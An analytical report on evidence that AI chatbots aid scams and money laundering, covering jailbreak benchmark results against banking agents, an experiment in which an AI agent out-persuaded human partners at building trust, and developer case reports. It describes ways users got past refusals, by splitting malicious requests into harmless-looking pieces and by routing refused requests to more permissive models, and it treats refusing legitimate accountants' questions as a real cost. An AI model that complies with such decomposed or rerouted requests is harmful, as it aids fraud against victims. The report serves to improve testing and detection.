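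In the compliance and anti-money-laundering workplaces, attack success rates ranged from 11.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 52.1% against Qwen3-Max. The three models that resisted attacks best overall were each weakest in this area. Trying several methods also helped attackers. Across all 31 workplaces, only 6.7% of attacks on Haiku succeeded, but at least one of eight methods worked on 26% of the weaknesses that the researchers had built in.

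This test predicts that criminals will find ways to manipulate banks' AI systems. It provides little evidence about chatbots as advisers, since the attacker could have written every message himself. A real bank would also have other controls, such as employees who review large transfers.

*FraudBench* (2026) scores banking agents on both the share of fraudulent cases they handle safely and the share of matching legitimate cases they complete without an unnecessary refusal or referral. The second score exposes agents that avoid fraud by turning everyone away. A similar pair of scores would be useful for chatbots, because a model could avoid helping launderers by refusing every question about invoices, including legitimate ones from accountants.

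Capable agents could also help investigators. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on tracing stolen cryptocurrency in real cases. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, GPT-6 Astra used 48 rounds and about 7.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A simpler case took seven rounds and about 90,000 tokens. Those figures measure how much processing the work took, not whether the agent found the money. But an estimate of how AI will change laundering should account for investigators' use of it too.

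### A week with an AI partner

Tests on models can't show how people react to the models, so Gressel and colleagues combined their interviews with an experiment on trust, which a romance scammer has to build before asking for money.

The interviews took place between 2022 and 2025. To protect the insiders, the interviewers took detailed notes instead of recording them. Two researchers separately classified some of the notes and largely agreed. Like the former compound workers who spoke to reporters, the insiders described people using chatbots rather than being replaced by them. The main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model to hold the conversations.

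In the experiment, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. They thought both were people, but one was an AI agent that mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners came from the same university as the lead researcher and had six hours of training. Both the humans and the AI agent followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though they talked only about friendship.

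On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%, or roughly ten people and four. Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for overall trust. The p-value was 0.007, meaning that a difference at least as large would be unlikely if people trusted both partners equally. On two of the more specific scales, reliability and trust in online communication, the difference could more easily have been due to chance.

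The result is striking but uncertain. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end, so each remaining volunteer accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The volunteers were mostly well-educated people connected with a university. They also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's message.

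The human partners weren't professional scammers, either. A worker with months of practice might have done much better than 18%, which would narrow the AI's lead. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone $10,000.

Gressel and colleagues expect AI to take over more scam conversations as it becomes cheaper, possibly until it can run a whole scam. They also expect people to keep handling the final extraction of money, but they base this on the interviews, since the experiment tested only trust-building.

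Researchers also tested whether three commercial filters could spot romance scams in 250 invented conversations, each lasting seven days. None of the filters correctly identified any of the scams. Meta's Llama Guard 3, one of the three, flagged 98% of invented tax scams, which tend to contain threats and urgent demands. The romance conversations were friendly, and nothing in them looked like a crime.

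### What nobody learns from a compliance rate

Strise's prediction was that chatbots would make people better at laundering money. To test it, researchers would have to measure uplift, which for this purpose is:

uplift = success rate with a model − success rate with a search engine alone

Suppose 100 volunteers with no experience try a simulated laundering task. Half have a chatbot and a search engine, and the other half have only the search engine. If 30 of the 50 with the chatbot succeed and 25 of the 50 without it do, the uplift is 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points.

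A chatbot with a high compliance rate may still provide no uplift if its users could have found the same methods in court judgments. Windows Central acknowledged in its article on Strise that such information had always been available, but thought a chatbot differed by summarizing the important parts. That could well save time, but it wouldn't necessarily help a beginner get money past a bank.

Conversely, a model could refuse every openly criminal request in a benchmark and still help a launderer by translating his messages or correcting his invoices.

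Neither the financial benchmarks nor Strise's demonstration measured uplift for laundering, because neither compared people attempting the task with and without a chatbot. The romance-baiting experiment came closer by comparing success rates among people. But it compared an AI agent with human partners working without AI, while the scammers in the interviews usually combined human work with AI. Measuring uplift would require comparing human partners who had a chatbot with others who had only a search engine.

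A search engine is also a poor baseline for measuring how much a chatbot helps a professional laundering broker, who can already ask suppliers, mules and other brokers, and reuse templates that worked recently. A chatbot could greatly help a beginner while adding almost nothing to what a broker can already do. Researchers would have to test both groups to find out, and they would probably struggle to recruit brokers.

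Researchers could legally test whether chatbots help people explain suspicious deposits to a bank. Volunteers would write an explanation for a $10,000 deposit into an imaginary company's account, some with a chatbot and some with only a search engine. Bank compliance staff would then decide which explanations to accept without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. The result would apply only to the written side of laundering, since volunteers could not ethically recruit a mule or move a victim's money.

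## Where the predictions and the record agree and differ

Tests and the record agree most about the beginning of a scam. In an experiment, chatbots were good at winning trust, and scammers do use them to talk to victims. The biggest difference is over laundering. Testers who persisted got many models to help with financial crimes, but there appears to be no well-documented case of a chatbot helping someone layer the proceeds of a scam.

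| Step | What tests implied | What observers found | Grade of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting paid | A chatbot can win a stranger's trust, and filters miss friendly scam messages | Scammers wrote and translated payment demands with ChatGPT | Direct observation | Agree |
| Office work | Nothing, because the financial tests asked about crimes | Scam centres kept staff records and translated instructions with ChatGPT | Direct observation | The tests missed it |
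| Accounts and identity | Models give way under pressure, and attackers can deceive a bank's AI agents | Scammers forged passports with ChatGPT, and criminals laundered money through accounts opened with suspected deepfakes | Direct observation for the passports, mostly inference for the accounts | Partly agree, mainly for images |
| Layering | Persistent testers can get help with financial crimes, including laundering | No well-documented case involving scam proceeds | Expectation | Not confirmed |
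| Cash-out | Models often help with false invoicing when testers persist | Sellers offer AI-made documents and ways past live checks | Inference | Unresolved |

The verdict on accounts and identity is a generous one, since OpenAI does not report anyone opening an account with the Poipet passports.

"Direct observation" covers only what people asked a chatbot to do, because some of what they told it may be false. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes propagandists who asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. A scam manager reporting to his boss may have the same reason to exaggerate, so even if a log shows that he had ChatGPT write up the day's takings, the figures may be invented.

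The office work wasn't limited to payrolls. OpenAI found scammers at the fake dating agency using ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments with names such as "Lead Generation". None of the 14 categories in the benchmark by Hou and colleagues covers these tasks, which is understandable because office work such as translation isn't in itself a financial crime.

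### Whole crimes and small tasks

Most requests in the financial benchmarks are for help with something recognisably criminal. Hou and colleagues built nearly two thirds of their requests from court judgments and practice exams for financial analysts, and took the rest from existing safety datasets. A court judgment describes what the defendant did and which law he broke, so a request based on one tends to make the crime obvious. Someone committing that crime has no reason to describe it so fully.

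The broker in the $10,000 example could ask only for translations, totals and invoices, and never mention laundering. Such requests look much more like the documented ones from scam networks, which were mostly for translations, messages, documents and code.

The scoring can also depend on the crime being visible in the request. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* deducts two points if a model fails to flag a request as illicit, and three if it accepts a cover story such as academic research. Those penalties make sense when the request contains a warning sign. But the broker doesn't need a cover story to have "please send the balance today" translated into Vietnamese, and it would be unfair to penalize a model for missing a crime that the message doesn't reveal.

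Criminals in other fields have already broken their work into pieces like this. In a case OpenAI reported in October 2025, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious content. He then asked for pieces of code that weren't malicious by themselves, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who built malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over smaller sessions.

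Neither man was laundering money, and writing malware takes much more code than moving money does. The cases are still useful because they show what users do after a refusal, which a test that stops at the first refusal can't measure. Hou and colleagues continue past the first refusal in their attack tests, but they try to get a complete answer to the original criminal request, and a launderer may not need one.

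### Five explanations for the missing cases

There are at least five possible reasons why so little evidence connects chatbots with layering. Each predicts something that investigators could look for:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Specialists already sell the service | Scam crews' chats mention fees and deliveries, but not routes for the money |
| Refusals deter or divert users | Developers' logs contain refused laundering requests, and some users then try another model |
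| Each request looks innocent | Developers find laundering only after something else has exposed the user |
| Launderers run models on their own computers | Police find such models on seized machines |
| Investigators don't look for it or don't publish it | Cases appear once somebody searches for them |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer may differ between a scam crew and its broker.

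### Specialists already do the work

A scam crew has little need for laundering advice if it can pay a broker 15% and receive clean-looking cryptocurrency. Criminals can also buy much of what they need separately. Europol describes small, specialised dark web platforms that sell bank accounts, stolen card data and tools for getting past one-time passwords. Some of these platforms vet or restrict their members.

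This fits the OpenAI cases well, because most of the users were crew members and their managers, who would have handed the laundering to somebody else. A few even told ChatGPT that they worked as scammers. If people this careless had been responsible for layering, some of them would probably have asked ChatGPT about it.

Buying from specialists has risks, though. Europol reports widespread mistrust on dark web markets, where operators often shut down suddenly and keep their users' money. A crew that has lost money this way might do more of its own laundering, and a chatbot could then be useful.

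The bigger weakness is that this explanation covers only the brokers' customers. A broker could still use a chatbot for his own messages and paperwork. OpenAI's scam cases don't show whether brokers do this, because the networks OpenAI describes are scam crews. To settle the question, a developer would have to identify a laundering broker among its users and publish what he had asked.

### Refusals and innocent-looking requests

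A mainstream chatbot would probably have refused to help a launderer who asked openly. He could then have given up, reworded the request or tried another model. The refusal would have stopped him from getting help only if he gave up.

There is good evidence from other fields that some users go elsewhere when a chatbot refuses. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports that suggested the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

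Anthropic found a more systematic arrangement on a platform that served life-science researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers set it up to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. They also wrote a software test that failed if one of those requests reached Claude. A broker wouldn't need such a system, since he could open another chatbot himself.

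For laundering itself, this explanation lacks supporting evidence. OpenAI mentions no refused request about moving money in its accounts of the Myanmar centre, the dating agency and the Poipet network. Developers may leave refusals out of their reports, but OpenAI did mention them in its malware cases. A lack of demand therefore seems a better explanation than refusals for scam crews, while the question remains open for brokers.

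The third explanation is that launderers do ask chatbots for help, but in requests that look ordinary. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that "a meaningful share" of threat activity is in a grey zone, where a request to translate a text or create a website could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with the Russian procurement manager's ordinary-looking paperwork.

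This explanation is hard to disprove because it predicts little visible evidence. But a developer can partly test it by rereading a criminal network's ordinary messages after identifying the network. OpenAI did this with the Poipet network, and treated records of wage deductions and loan repayments as possible signs of forced labour. The same investigators could have recognised instructions to a money mule, but OpenAI reports none.

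Innocent-looking requests therefore do little to explain the lack of laundering in a network that OpenAI had already exposed. They explain much better why OpenAI might never have noticed a broker, since his translations and invoices would look just like a small trading company's.

### Models on private computers

A developer can't read a launderer's conversations with a downloaded model that he runs on his own computer, and banning him can achieve little. For example, Anthropic's report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, with the finished platform running on local models. Anthropic banned him, which disrupted his development work but not the platform.

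A Chinese defence researcher also ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the OpenAI user from Chinese law enforcement described operations that used locally installed models. These people worked for governments or on military projects and had technical skills or staff. Scam compounds have mostly used ChatGPT and other commercial models, which would be a poor choice if their main concern were keeping conversations away from American companies.

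Brokers may be more careful than crews, because a chat that contains account numbers could help police find the money. They could also afford the equipment to run their own models, and several downloadable models readily gave harmful answers when testers pushed them. But there is no published example of anyone using a self-hosted model to launder scam proceeds, and finding one would probably take a seized computer or a witness.

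### What investigators look for

The source of a tip affects what developers find. The Poipet and task-scam inquiries began with leads from WhatsApp and its owner, Meta. A messaging company can see how scammers approach people, but usually not where a bank transfer goes next. A tip from a bank would start with an account, so it would be more likely to lead to a mule or a broker.

Developers also organise their reports in ways that leave little room for laundering. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse. One is scams and fraud, illustrated by the dating apps case, but laundering has no category of its own. In OpenAI's October 2025 report, only one of the seven case-study chapters is about scams, though it covers several networks.

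A launderer could still appear under another heading, such as cybercrime. But an analyst looking for scam messages may treat the bookkeeping as background. OpenAI's description of the Myanmar centre mentions its "financial accounts" only in those two words. If those accounts belonged to money mules, OpenAI may already have the relevant evidence in its files.

### How much publication bias could hide

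Publication bias means that published cases differ systematically from unpublished ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Readers therefore can't estimate how common laundering is by counting how often it appears in its report.

Even without any bias, a small number of cases can miss a practice completely. Suppose 5% of the networks that developers disrupt have used a chatbot for laundering, and the developers publish 20 networks chosen at random. Each published network has a 95% chance of not involving laundering, so the chance that none of them does is:

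0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Readers would see no laundering case more than a third of the time, although one network in twenty was doing it. The chance changes quickly with the number of cases and the true share:

| Networks published | If 5% involve laundering | If 10% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 40 | 13% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |

Twenty cases without laundering would be strong evidence against a share of 20%, but not against 5%. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but far fewer are relevant here, because many were spreading propaganda or writing malware and may have had no scam proceeds to launder.

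The calculation also assumes that developers would notice the laundering and mention it. If they did so in only half of the networks where it happened, the visible share would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of seeing no case among 20 would rise to 60%.

Cases aren't published at random, and laundering cases could be more or less likely to be published than others. If they were three times as likely, they would make up about 14% of published cases, and the chance of seeing none among 20 would be 5%. If they were half as likely, that chance would be 59%.

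Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on what the chatbot did. Anthropic would have had good reason to publish a case in which Claude planned a route for stolen money through several countries, because it would have been notable and novel. A case in which Claude translated ten messages to a mule might have seemed too ordinary to publish. The lack of published cases is therefore better evidence against the first kind of use than against the second.

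Scale and impact also affect which cases companies publish. Anthropic published the dating-app case although it involved no new technique, and noted that it was much larger than the romance-scam bot of 2025. According to CNA, OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 covered two influence operations, one of which was the first OpenAI had disrupted to reach the second-highest level on a scale of impact. A broker who saved an hour a day on his correspondence would be less likely to appear in such a report.

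Developers could reduce this problem by publishing counts. Anthropic did something similar for biology when it searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Including the harmless projects is important because it shows what share of the research was worrying. Developers could similarly count how many of the scam accounts they banned in a month had been used to ask about money mules, onward transfers or false invoices. The count would be worth publishing even if it were zero.

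### OpenAI's three-to-one estimate

OpenAI has published one figure comparing good and bad uses of ChatGPT in this area, an October 2025 estimate that people use it to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to run them. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, and that it had helped somebody recognise each of the scam operations described.

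The estimate is good news for potential victims, but it also implies a lot of criminal use. If people used ChatGPT to identify scams three million times a month, a ratio of three to one would mean that scammers used it a million times a month. Because OpenAI says "up to", the ratio could be lower and the criminal use higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of scam uses.

It also doesn't explain what counts as one use. The definition could make an enormous difference, because a person checking a suspicious text may need only one message, while a scammer may hold conversations all day. Anthropic could count the Chinese dating-app studio as one customer, thousands of personas or millions of messages.

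Protective uses are also probably easier to count than criminal ones, because people trying to identify a scam usually ask whether something is a scam, while a scammer may only ask for a translation. If OpenAI recognised every protective use but only half of the criminal ones, an apparent ratio of three protective uses to one criminal use would really be 1.5 to one.

The ratio also doesn't measure money. OpenAI doesn't report how many people avoided paying after ChatGPT warned them, or how much scammers earned with its help. One successful scam could cost more than people would have lost to hundreds of text messages that ChatGPT correctly identified as scams.

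The estimate provides almost no information about laundering. OpenAI doesn't separate requests about moving money from requests about persuading victims, and a broker's invoice might not count as a scam use at all. If a recruit asked whether a job forwarding payments was a scam, his question could be counted on the protective side of the ratio, although it would be direct evidence of mule recruitment. Neither this account nor the Poipet report includes a count of financial-crime requests.

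### Changes to the tests

The record supports adding ordinary tasks to the benchmarks. Hou and colleagues filtered out requests because a model would answer them. Researchers could build a second set from requests of that kind, such as translations and invoices, and add the surrounding facts that make them criminal.

One way to do this would be to repeat a task, adding context each time. In the first version, a user asks for a translation of a payment reminder. In the second, he adds that the recipient must forward the money before the bank freezes the account. In the third, he says the money came from a scam victim. A good model should help in the first case and refuse in the third. The second would show how it handles a suspicious request that could still be innocent.

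Tests should also cover whole accounts, since that is how developers look for abuse. Researchers could simulate a week of requests from a broker and mix them with requests from honest accountants and exporters. They would need to measure false alarms as carefully as correct detections. Suppose 100 of a million users launder money, and a detector finds 90 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be a launderer.

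Safety instructions should also be tested on ordinary tasks. When Hou and colleagues added a general safety reminder, Qwen2.5's compliance with requests in Chinese fell from 68% to 29% under one type of attack. Finance-specific instructions helped less with another model, GLM-4, whose compliance under a different attack fell only from 90% to 72%. Such instructions can work only if the model detects a problem, so they would probably make little difference to a plain translation request.

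The tests could use languages that match the record more closely. Hu and colleagues translated their requests into Hausa, a West African language, to see whether models were easier to attack in a language with less training data. Documented scam networks have used Urdu, Indonesian, Swahili and Kinyarwanda, among others. The tests should also include image requests, because the forgeries from Poipet were images. Hou and colleagues tested only text but plan to go beyond it.

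Researchers also have good reason to keep the direct questions about laundering. Models refuse these questions because of their training, and a new version could refuse them less reliably. Repeating a fixed set of them with each new model is an easy way to detect such a change.

Some people do ask openly, as the Iranian user and the Russian procurement manager did. If refusals are one reason so few cases are documented, dropping the questions would remove a check on a safeguard that works.

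Direct questions may also be the most realistic test for beginners. Most of what developers have published about scams concerns organised networks, which can pay a broker. Someone who has just committed a first fraud may have no broker or mule and may not know what to do next, so he might ask a chatbot directly.
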